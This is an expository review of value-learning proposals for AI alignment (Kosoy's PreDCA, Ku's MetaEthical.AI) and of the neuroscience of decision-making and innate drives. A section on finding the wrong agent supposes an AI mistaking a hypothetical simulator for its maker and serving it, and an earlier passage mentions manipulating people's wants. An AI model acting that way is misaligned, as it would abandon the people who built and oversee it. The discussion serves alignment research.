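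Under each hypothesis, the AI would pick out the running programs that behave like agents and then look for its precursors, which are the agents that could have prevented it from existing. The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. The AI would then classify the precursors to find the humans, perhaps using a rough model from neuroscience. It would pursue a combination of the humans' utility functions, inferred from how they were before the AI could influence them. It would therefore gain nothing by manipulating people into wanting something easier.

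### Scoring goals against random policies

To infer an agent's utility function, Kosoy asks how rarely a random policy would do as well by that function as the agent does. For a program G and a utility function U, the score is

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

where G* is the policy that the program follows, π is a policy drawn at random, and U(π) is the utility that would result if π took the program's place. The probability that U is the agent's real utility function is then proportional to 2^(g(G|U) − K(U)), where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. A goal is plausible if the agent achieves it unusually well and the goal is simple to describe.

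For example, suppose a mouse in a maze faces 20 forks and finds the only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible routes that leads to water. The goal "reach the water" gets g = 20, because only one in 2²⁰ random routes does as well. If the goal takes six bits to describe, its total is 20 − 6 = 14. "Make exactly these 20 turns" also gets g = 20, but takes about 20 bits to describe, so its total is around zero. Every route does at least as well as the mouse's at "avoid the water", so that goal gets g = 0 and a negative total.

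The score also allows for mistakes. Suppose the mouse takes a wrong turn near the end, and only one random route in 1,024 gets as close to the water. For the goal of getting close to the water, g falls to 10 and the total score to about 4. The goal that just lists the mouse's turns still scores about zero, so the water goal remains more probable, by a factor of about 16.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kosoy's score gives credit only for pursuing a goal well, which means Kosoy is assuming that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann allowed every possible planner, and they would call this a normative assumption. It is a mild one, though, and it rules out the reversed explanations that simplicity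 alone could not.

The result depends a good deal on how the random policies are drawn. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, g can keep growing throughout an animal's life, while a description of its brain stays the same length. Suppose the brain takes a million bits to describe and the animal makes two million left-or-right choices. The goal "do whatever this brain would do" then gets a total of one million. The animal's real goal might get only 800,000, because the animal makes mistakes and many random policies would do as well. The AI would conclude that the animal's only goal is to do whatever its brain would do, which is one of the degenerate explanations from the behavioural case.

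Giving simpler policies a higher probability in the random draw solves this problem. The draw would then produce the brain's policy with a probability of about one in 2 to the power of a million, so no goal could get a g much above a million. The contrived goal takes about a million bits to describe, so it ends up near zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses measures of this kind and finds that they typically reject contrived goals.

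### What became of PreDCA

Kosoy renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation in 2023 and later Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but much better. Kosoy described the proposal in 2023 as still informal, and she points out a difficulty with its central inference step. An AI can infer an agent's utility function more or less perfectly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, but an agent that good leaves no room for improvement. For any real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. To address this, Kosoy suggests giving the AI more computing power than the person it imitates.

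Even an ideal agent may fit more than one utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, the two must be essentially equivalent. In a later note, she acknowledged that the conjecture is false as stated but that other versions might be true. The original framework also could only treat additional computations as good, never as bad, which made it hard to represent someone who wants less suffering. Kosoy now reports a seemingly satisfactory solution to this problem.

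Only a few people are working on the underlying theory. An undated funding request, Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, sought money to hire a third researcher to join Kosoy and Appel, but raised nothing. It calls superimitation "one candidate approach" to a provably safe AI and lists other topics as the group's main focus. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a January 2026 call for mentorship applicants. MetaEthical.AI seems less active, since the newest post about it on Ku's forum profile as of July 2026 was the 2021 talk.

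### Does a rock have a decision algorithm?

Both proposals assume there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that there is no interesting fact of this kind, because every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states).

Suppose that over three minutes the animal in the trench goes from "right, hungry" to "left, hungry" to "left, full", while a nearby rock warms in the sun from 20.1 to 20.2 to 20.3 degrees. If 20.1 degrees stands for "right, hungry", 20.2 for "left, hungry" and 20.3 for "left, full", then the rock has gone through the same sequence of mental states as the animal. A longer translation of the same kind could match the rock's states to a whole human life.

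David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also make the correct transitions in situations that did not occur. If the second smell had come from the right, the animal's smell cell would have been in a different state, but the rock would have warmed up just the same. Chalmers found that this requirement is not quite enough, because a simple device with a clock and a dial can meet it for simple automata. He therefore also required distinct parts of the computation's state to correspond to distinct parts of the physical system. The animal's memory of a smell and its hunger are in separate cells, and either can change without the other, whereas a single temperature has no such parts.

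Ku draws on Chalmers's account of implementation and requires the two routes to agree for all possible inputs, which rules out the rock. Compression is a further safeguard if it counts the length of the translation f as well as the length of the decision algorithm. The rock's translation is just a list matching temperatures to mental states, as long as the history it is supposed to explain. If the length of f didn't count, an interpreter could build an entire imaginary mind into f.

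Chalmers's reply defeats the claim that everything computes everything, but it does not single out one computation per brain. The deluded avoider and the self-defeating avoider both pass his test, because they get every transition right, including those that never happen, and match smell and hunger to separate cells. So Ku's other criteria are still needed.

PreDCA's test for whether a program is running also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it excludes the rock for much the same reason. Kosoy accepts that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, and expects the ascription to become stable only for systems that pursue goals strongly. Logical connections between programs create a different weakness in her test. Suppose one program searches a mathematical theory for a contradiction, and another searches for a proof that the theory has none. They can't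 both succeed. If only one of them is running, an AI that imagines a different result for the other must also imagine a different result for the running one, so it will conclude that both are running.

The test therefore detects programs whose results the universe contains information about, whether or not the universe runs them. Kosoy answers that running a person produces many intermediate results, including everything the person does, and a program that shares only one final answer with a person would lack them. This makes an AI unlikely to mistake a mathematical search for a human being, but it doesn't give a general way to distinguish running a program from containing information about its results.

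### Desires that depend on the world

A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk argued that nobody can determine a system's goals from its internal workings alone. The commenter gave the example of a thermostat containing a metal strip that bends as it warms and closes a switch. If the switch turns on an air conditioner, the thermostat keeps the room cool, but if it turns on a heater, the same strip makes a warm room hotter. The commenter also imagined a new superintelligence that first meets a human with a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. It might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it met humans in their ancestral environment instead, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same in both cases.

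Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a brain refers to outside things when its reasoning makes more sense if we assume it has concepts such as "the cause of these sensations". A concept's intension is the rule that determines what it picks out in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals in our world, but they have different intensions. Ku locates intensions inside the brain, while the brain's surroundings determine what they pick out.

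This is a good answer for goals that a person can think about. Someone with a wire in their brain may still have a concept of their children and want them to be well, and an AI with a complete model of the brain could find both. The answer is weaker for drives that the brain does not represent as being about anything. An innate liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads many people to soft drinks. On Ku's account, the drive would probably refer only to the taste. Accepting this would mean that much of what biologists would call the drive's purpose is not part of the person's values.

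The commenter also had a deeper objection. Ku attributes beliefs and desires to a brain when doing so explains it better, and the commenter asked for whom the explanation would be better. An intelligence that could track every particle in a brain would predict the person's next move more accurately from physics than from psychology, and would not need the person's "wants". The commenter would want such an intelligence to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. Ku's compression criterion gives a reason to use psychology even when physics predicts better, because the psychological description is shorter. But preferring short descriptions to exact ones is another choice by the designer, and people's own standards might favour a different description.

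PreDCA accounts for the environment directly, because it scores a policy by its results in a hypothesised universe. A thermostat wired to a heater and one wired to an air conditioner produce different results and so get different goals. But results can mislead when a person lacks information. The coffee drinker who has never noticed the café near her door does poorly at getting coffee quickly, so an AI that looked only at results might decide that she enjoys the walk. The 2023 version addresses this by inferring the person's prior beliefs along with their utility function. That brings back some of the ambiguity of the animal in the trench, where odd beliefs and odd desires could cancel out.

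### Finding the wrong agent

An AI that searches the universe for its makers could also settle on the wrong one. It might consider the hypothesis that it is inside a simulation run by some other intelligence. Such hypotheses can be simpler than the real history of the AI's construction, so an AI that favours simple hypotheses might take one seriously. The simulator would then be a precursor, and the AI might serve it instead of the engineer who built the AI.

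Kosoy originally planned to discard any hypothesis in which a precursor did not look like a human, an animal or an earlier AI. She later relied on timing. The user reads what the AI writes within moments, and the AI sees the user react. A simulator has to compute both sides of this exchange, so Kosoy argues that it cannot loosen the loop between the AI and the user. The AI would count any agent within a certain threshold as a user, and would reject hypotheses with no user or more than one. Kosoy is more worried about a simulation that contains only a rough sketch of the user, because the sketch might not register as an agent. Dealing with that case probably requires mathematics that does not exist yet.

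Ku avoids the search because the brains are part of the input, but someone still has to decide where a brain's decision-making begins and ends. Kosoy faces the same question. She asks whether a person's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the edge of the brain or of the cortex, and whether inner speech counts as an input or an output. She hopes a mature theory will determine the boundary without anyone having to specify it, and speculates that it would treat part of a person's mental life as communication with an internal computer. The "behaviour" from which the AI infers goals would then include some thoughts.

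A brain may also contain several agents. Kosoy proposes starting with the simplest model, a person as a single agent, and complicating it only if it clearly fails. She answers the objection that people have no utility functions at all by arguing that asking which AI we should build already treats us as agents with values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which has no exact definition but is still useful in astronomy. Different reasonable ways of locating the sun's centre of mass give nearly the same answer, but nobody has shown that this is true of a person's values, which makes the comparison less convincing.

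### Definitions that no computer can follow exactly

Both proposals use Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every object. Real compression software finds a short description of an object but can't guarantee that it is the shortest. It would fail to compress a million digits of π, for instance, although a few lines of code can generate them. An AI that used such software to compare decision algorithms could therefore overlook how simple the right one is and choose another.

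According to Ku, this is the only uncomputable step in MetaEthical.AI that anyone has identified, and a finite approximation could replace it. The remaining steps are computable, but Ku says they may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even if each were only on or off, there would be 2 to the power of 86 billion brain states, and the two routes have to agree in all of them. By 2019, Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

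Kosoy similarly treats her definition as a description of what the AI should optimise, not a procedure for it to run. Learning algorithms can already approach ideal performance in small, simple environments without checking every hypothesis. She hopes a similar algorithm will be possible here, but does not yet know what it would be.

In practice, an AI would have to estimate people's values from incomplete evidence. The commenter with the thermostat encouraged Ku to consider all kinds of data about people instead of reading preferences from the brain alone. Ku agreed that a scaled-down version would make its best guess from such data, but thought the AI would still need an accurate concept of what it was guessing. Brain recordings would then be one kind of evidence among several, useful to the extent that they reveal how a brain compares its options.

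## What is known about how brains make choices?

Neuroscientists can explain several parts of choosing fairly well, including how a brain weighs noisy evidence, learns what to expect and compares one food with another. Most of the evidence comes from animals that make the same simple choice hundreds of times for a sip of water or juice. Recordings show which neurons are active before a choice. To find out whether those neurons help produce the choice, researchers have to perturb them, which they can seldom do in people.

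### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Suppose a woman watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge whether most of them are drifting left or right. Any single glimpse may mislead her. In the standard account, called the drift-diffusion model, her brain keeps a running total x of the evidence. She answers when x reaches an upper threshold for "right" or a lower one for "left". Over a short time dt, the total changes by

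dx = v dt + σ dW

where v is the average strength of the evidence and σ dW is random noise.

In a simplified version, each glimpse moves the total by one step, and six glimpses in ten point the correct way. If she answers as soon as the total is three steps from zero, she will be correct about 77% of the time and need about eight glimpses on average. Waiting until the total is six steps from zero raises her accuracy to about 92% but takes about 25 glimpses on average.

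Researchers also apply the model to choices between snacks, where v depends on how much more the person likes one snack than the other. A slow choice might mean that she likes both about equally or that she is being careful. Her consistency helps to distinguish these explanations, because people choose more consistently when they are careful and less consistently when they like the options about equally. Unlike a single choice, response times can therefore show how strong a preference is.

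In people, the model is supported mostly by how well it fits their choices and response times. In monkeys and rodents, neurons in several areas of the cortex fire faster and faster before a choice, as a running total would. But Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, point out that silencing such areas has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. An experiment in mice also supports the model, although the mice were judging time, not choosing between goods. *Complementary cognitive roles for D2-MSNs and D1-MSNs during interval timing* describes a drift-diffusion model of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. The model predicted that disrupting either of two types of neuron would slow the mice's responses, and it did.

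### Looking for the seat of choice

If silencing one area changes little, other areas may serve the same function. Meshulam and colleagues looked for such areas as part of the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories in Europe and the United States ran the same experiment. They trained 139 mice to turn a small wheel with their front paws. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by steering it to the centre. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time. The mice learned to use this pattern, and still chose correctly about 59% of the time when the patch was invisible.

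The laboratories recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, although that count includes signals that mix several cells. They isolated 75,708 neurons well. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it, even after the analysis allowed for the patch and the mouse's expectations. Only 0.5% responded to the side of the patch in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. Signals of the coming choice appeared in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest were in the midbrain and hindbrain, and many areas of the cortex had weaker ones.

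Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems handle a given decision. Someone hoping to read a decision algorithm from a brain therefore can't expect to find all of it in one small region. But the map is correlational, so it doesn't show that every region with a choice signal helps to make the choice. Some of these regions may instead be preparing the movement or receiving a copy of the command.

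The map also comes from a task in which mice judged where a patch was. The mice presumably wanted the water on nearly every trial, so their choices provide little evidence about how a brain decides what it wants.

### Learning from surprises

The mice had to learn that steering the patch to the centre brings water. In an influential theory, a brain learns such things from reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and what it got. Let V(s) be the value of a situation s, meaning the total reward expected from there on, with later rewards counting for less. When an animal passes from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the temporal-difference error is

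δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount on the future. The animal then adds αδ to V(s), where α is its learning rate.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone, waits through a pause and then gets juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all values start at zero. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the situation before it stays at zero.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the pause starts | Error when the juice is due |
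|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial the juice is only half as surprising, but the start of the pause is now better than expected. Over further trials the error moves earlier until it occurs only at the tone.

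Midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine behave much like this. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 that 55–80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more for unexpected rewards and for cues that predicted reward. The same neurons did not respond to fully expected rewards and fired less when an expected reward did not come.

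Experiments on rats show that the dopamine signal can cause learning. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a tone added to the light, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue. The evidence from people is more limited. Researchers have measured rapid dopamine changes in the striatum of patients during brain surgery, and found error signals for both the rewards the patients got and the rewards another choice would have brought. Drugs that raise or lower dopamine activity also affect how well people learn from gains.

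However, a dopamine burst does not measure reward. In the example, the trained monkey's neurons respond to the tone, although the monkey wants the juice. With V as the potential, the error δ also has the same form as the altered rewards that researchers cannot tell apart from the true reward by observing behaviour. An AI that treated dopamine as reward could therefore go wrong in a new environment. To recover r from δ, researchers would also have to know V. The formula takes r as given, and much of r presumably comes from innate drives.

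### Coding a range of rewards

An average can't distinguish a certain six drops of juice from an even chance of two drops or ten. In distributional reinforcement learning, different neurons learn different predictions because they give different weights to good and bad surprises. A neuron's prediction V settles where the two balance:

α⁺ E[max(r − V, 0)] = α⁻ E[max(V − r, 0)]

Here α⁺ is the weight on good surprises, α⁻ is the weight on bad ones, and E is an average over the possible rewards. For the gamble between two drops and ten, a neuron with equal weights settles at six. One that weights good surprises three times as heavily settles at eight, and one that weights bad surprises three times as heavily settles at four. For the certain six drops, all three settle at six. The spread of predictions therefore contains information about the risk.

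*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises recordings that fit this account. Dopamine neurons switch from a negative to a positive response at different reward sizes, and these differences correlate with how the neurons weight good and bad surprises. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extends the finding to single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, although the theory does not explain all the variation among these neurons.

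This evidence is correlational and comes from animals. It could matter for value learning because many people prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. An AI that read only the average prediction would miss the information about risk that these preferences depend on.

### The dispute over dopamine

The strongest challenge to the prediction-error theory came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn mainly by checking their memory, after a reward or other important event, for what came before it. In their account, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Looking back can give a very different answer from predicting forward. If a bell rings before every meal but only one ring in ten is followed by a meal, an animal looking back from a meal will always find a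 bell, even though the bell is a poor predictor of meals.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the theories made different predictions. In one, mice with no experience of sugar water received drops of it at random, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should be high at first and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that they liked it. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from three seconds to nine. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, even though a later reward should make the tone less valuable.

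The main reply is *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* by Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025). They taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time, then added extra water at other times. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others it followed a different odour. The first odour preceded half of all rewards in both groups, so a theory that animals learn by looking back from rewards to what came before them predicts similar results. But only the mice that got extra water without warning licked less at the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell much further than the other group's.

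The temporal-difference formula can explain this, but only if the brain divides time into the right situations. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, which raises V(s) and shrinks the improvement when the odour arrives. Qian and colleagues found that a version that assumes perfect timing by the mice over the whole interval wrongly predicts a fall in both groups. Because researchers can choose the situations, they have considerable freedom to fit the theory to results after the fact. But neural networks trained on prediction errors developed a similar division by themselves, so the choice is not arbitrary.

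Two studies from 2026 favour alternatives to the standard prediction-error theory. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave mice the same tone and reward either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second only about nine, so both learned in roughly the same total time. A prediction-error model can match this if its learning rate grows with the time between rewards, but the standard theory doesn't explain why it would.

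The other study is *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026). Mice learned that sugar water followed each of two tones half the time, and then it stopped following tone A. Mice that heard only tone A during this period relearned the link within a few trials once the sugar water returned. Mice that also kept getting rewards after tone B relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it. Rewards that came without tone A seemed to have erased the memory linking tone A to sugar water. Suppressing dopamine neurons during those rewards preserved the memory, which is causal evidence that these neurons are involved in erasing it. Rewards after tone B erased the memory even when they came days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A, which is hard to explain if a memory is kept or lost while the tone is going unrewarded.

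Researchers have proposed a few other accounts of dopamine. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes experiments in which activating dopamine neurons led rats to link cues to later events without making the cues valuable. According to *The phantastic organ*, dopamine reflects confidence in the brain's current plan, a signal that would look the same as a prediction error in many experiments.

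Hardly anyone disputes that dopamine affects learning, or that its activity resembles a prediction error in simple tasks. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference theory substantially or to abandon it. If that theory is right, researchers who want to read goals from a brain could look for a stored value for each situation, but if Jeong and colleagues are right, they should look for a map of what causes what. The brain would use this map to work out its expectations as needed.

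### Habit and planning

Habit repeats actions that were rewarded before, while planning uses knowledge of what each action leads to. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task to tell the two apart in people. A participant first picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to a green pair of symbols 70% of the time and to a blue pair the other 30%, and the odds are reversed for symbol B. The participant then picks a symbol from that pair and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

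Suppose someone picks A, unexpectedly lands on the blue pair and wins. A person choosing by habit favours repeating A because a win followed it, while a planner favours B because it leads to blue more reliably. If the blue pair now seems worth 0.8 and the green pair 0.4, the planner values A at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 and B at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

Daw and colleagues found that people did some of each. They modelled the value of a first choice as

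Q = wQ_plan + (1 − w)Q_habit

where w is the weight on planning and differs from person to person. Brain scans showed signals in the striatum that reflected both kinds of value, which counts against a neat division into a planning region and a habit region. The evidence is human but correlational, and the mixture may be partly an artefact. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that when participants got clearer instructions, their choices looked almost entirely like planning. Some apparent habits may have been plans based on a misunderstanding of the game.

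Interventions in rats show that part of the brain uses knowledge of which events lead to which others. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* describes an experiment in which rats had to infer a cue's value from what they knew about other events. Switching off the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, disrupted both the rats' response to the cue and the dopamine signal the cue normally produced.

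An animal's needs also affect its dopamine signals. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution before choosing between them. Dopamine release quickly fell for the option they had just eaten, and returned to its earlier pattern when the rats were hungry again. A brain recording made just after a meal could therefore misrepresent how much someone cares about food.

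### Value signals in the cortex

To choose between a sandwich and a cinema ticket, a person has to compare things that have little in common. Economists suppose that people do this by putting both on a single scale of subjective value. *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction* (Cross, 2022) reviews evidence for such a scale in the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded orbitofrontal neurons while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of the chosen juice, and others tracked which juice the monkey had chosen.

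In human studies, participants often say how much they would pay for an item. The researchers then draw a price at random, and participants who bid at least that much buy the item at that price, so they do best by answering honestly. Brain scans show that activity in overlapping areas rises with the value of food, money, consumer goods and social rewards, although finer patterns for food and goods differ in some places. This evidence is correlational. Damage to the prefrontal cortex is closer to an intervention, and patients with such damage often seem unable to weigh the future consequences of their actions.

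Cross also studied how the brain builds these values and found that people's valuations of foods fitted a weighted sum of the nutrients they thought the foods contained. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex reflected these nutrients, and activity in both the lateral and medial parts reflected the overall value.

The brain's value signals are at least partly relative. When participants valued single items on some trials and bundles of items on others, the signal quickly rescaled to the range of values in the current context. A simple version of such a signal is (v − m)/d, where v is an option's value, and m and d are the average and spread of values in that context. Suppose single items are worth $4 on average with a spread of $2, and bundles $8 with a spread of $4. A single item worth $6 gives a signal of 1, while a bundle worth $6 gives −0.5.

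This is compatible with people having stable preferences, just as a sunny street is still brighter than a dim room when a camera adjusts its exposure to make them look equally bright. But it does mean that nobody can read the strength of a preference directly from the signal. An AI that tried might conclude that someone cares as much about which snack to have as about which job to take. Comparing different people's signals would be harder still. Researchers could calibrate the scale by asking people what they would pay, but they would then be relying on behaviour again.

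### Decisions outside the laboratory

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the options in advance and the subject learned the result within seconds. Moral decisions are rarely like that. Suppose a nurse discovers that a friend on her ward gave a patient the wrong drug and hid it. She has to think of the options herself, such as talking to her friend first, and imagine consequences she has never experienced. She has to weigh loyalty against the safety of future patients, and she may never find out whether she chose well.

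Some of the same machinery probably takes part. In 2010, Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned people judging hypothetical rescues in which they were told how many lives were at stake and the odds of saving them. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and medial orbitofrontal cortex tracked the combination of the two, much as it tracks the value of goods. But the experimenters supplied those numbers, and the nurse has no such number for loyalty. It is also unclear what would count as a reward or a prediction error when she remembers a promise to her friend.

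Cross used a somewhat richer task, scanning people while they played Atari video games. Features inside an artificial neural network trained on the same games matched activity in parts of the cortex that process vision and guide movement. But those features were complex and hard to interpret, unlike the nutrients in the food experiment. More natural tasks may therefore make the brain's representations harder to interpret, even when a model predicts them well. The Transmitter's survey of the field, *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), found that understanding natural behaviour and combining recordings across brain areas remain challenges for the coming decade.

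The existing models also don't explain how a brain determines how much evidence is enough, when to plan instead of following habit, and which features of a situation matter. In the laboratory, the instructions and task design largely settle these questions, but settling them may be most of the nurse's decision.

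## What do genes and cell types show about innate drives?

Theories of learning from reward assume that some things are already rewarding, and an animal can't have learned all of its rewards. The mice that Jeong and colleagues tested licked eagerly from their first drop of sugar water, so their genes must have built brains that already treated sugar as good. An innate drive is an unlearned tendency like this to seek or avoid something. Anyone who wants to copy human drives into an AI, or to separate a person's drives from what they have learned, needs to know which cells produce which drives. Researchers can now start from detailed catalogues of the brain's cell types, but still have much to work out about which drives those cells produce.

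### How sequencing sorts neurons into types

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so its RNA shows which genes are active. In single-cell sequencing, researchers separate brain tissue into individual cells, or into cell nuclei, which are easier to extract. They attach a different chemical barcode to the RNA from each one, sequence all the RNA together, and use the barcodes to trace it back to individual cells. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Software groups cells with similar rows into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate cell type.

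The software could go on splitting clusters almost indefinitely, so researchers need a rule for stopping. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) stopped when they could no longer tell groups apart by at least three marker genes, which are genes active in one group but not in the other. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found a similar number of clusters using a different procedure on separate mouse data. They also labelled the RNA of 500 genes in 59 thin slices of a mouse brain to see where each type is located.

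The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* covers the entire brain, but with tissue from only three donors. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) maps one small region in much finer detail, using tissue from 11 donors.

| Atlas | Coverage | Cells or nuclei | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langlieb and colleagues | Mouse brain | 4.4 million | 4,998 clusters |
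| Yao and colleagues | Mouse brain | 4.0 million | 5,322 clusters |
| Allen Institute | Human brain | Over 3 million | 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters |
| Tadross and colleagues | Human hypothalamus | 433,369 | 452 clusters, 413 of them neuronal |

These counts depend heavily on how many cells researchers sample and how finely they divide them into types. Earlier surveys of 500,000 to 700,000 mouse cells had found only several hundred types, according to *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*. The Allen Institute's *New Consensus Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy Available for Download and Programmatic Access* combines the two large mouse datasets into 6,721 clusters, more than either had alone. Herb and colleagues (2023) counted 108 types of neuron in the human hypothalamus, about a quarter of the later figure. The human totals therefore don't show that people have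 fewer cell types than mice.

The human data are still growing. A team led by Ashley Webb of the Buck Institute has published *HypoAD*, an atlas of 614,403 nuclei from the hypothalamus in ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Infosalus' *Alzheimer* reports that the nuclei came from 17 donors, seven of whom had early Alzheimer's.

### Why the deep brain has so many types

Both mouse atlases show the greatest variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and the brainstem (midbrain, pons and medulla). Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which handles most complex thought. Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the cortex, so heavier sampling of the deep brain does not explain their result. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports the same pattern in the human brain.

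*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review posted as a preprint in February, offers an explanation. It compares the number of neurons N in each region of the mouse brain with the number of neuron types T, and describes the relation as a power law:

T = kNᵇ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent b shows how quickly the number of types rises as regions get bigger. To use made-up values, a region with ten times as many neurons has about twice as many types if b is 0.3, and about 16 times as many if b is 1.2. The preprint reports that b is below one for the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, so the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons there. It reports a b above one for the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a structure near the striatum).

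The preprint attributes this difference to the division Byrnes proposed between learning and steering subsystems. Regions that learn within a lifetime can use the same few cell types for many purposes, because what they represent depends mostly on experience. Evolution can enlarge these regions by adding copies of the same unit, much as engineers can enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. This might explain how the human cortex became twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only about six million years.

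Innate behaviours are harder to build from copies. In swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla must activate dozens of muscles in the right order while adjusting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Hunger, nausea and the urge to mate each need different inputs, outputs and timing, so on this account they also need their own cell types. The preprint compares this innate circuitry to the part of a chess program that returns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program learns all its strategy, but this small component determines what it learns to do.

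An innate drive can be badly out of date. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. As the climate warms, migration and plant growth no longer coincide, but the caribou still follow day length because that is the cue evolution gave the drive. An AI with a faithful copy of a human drive would inherit the same weakness.

### Other explanations for the pattern

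The difference in exponents may largely reflect how the regions are laid out. Suppose two neighbouring areas each have a million neurons and 50 types. Together they have 50 types if they share all of them and 100 if they share none. Any region made up of small areas with their own types will therefore have an exponent of about one, whatever those areas do. Yao and colleagues describe the hypothalamus and brainstem roughly this way. They found more types in individual areas of the cortex than in many of the small clumps of neurons, called nuclei, that make up the deep brain. An exponent above one would need further explanation, but its exact value depends on where anatomists draw the borders between regions.

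A count of clusters also gives equal weight to every difference between cells. Yao and colleagues found that types in the deep brain tend to be closely related, whereas the cortex has fewer types, and these differ more from one another. Some of the differences may be left over from development. Transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on and off, and in an embryo they help to lay out the regions of the brain. Using 534 transcription-factor genes, Yao and colleagues assigned adult cells to the correct subclass (a broader group of related clusters) 94% of the time, compared with 98% using all 8,460 marker genes. Two neurons that do the same job in neighbouring areas might therefore fall into different clusters because they formed in different places.

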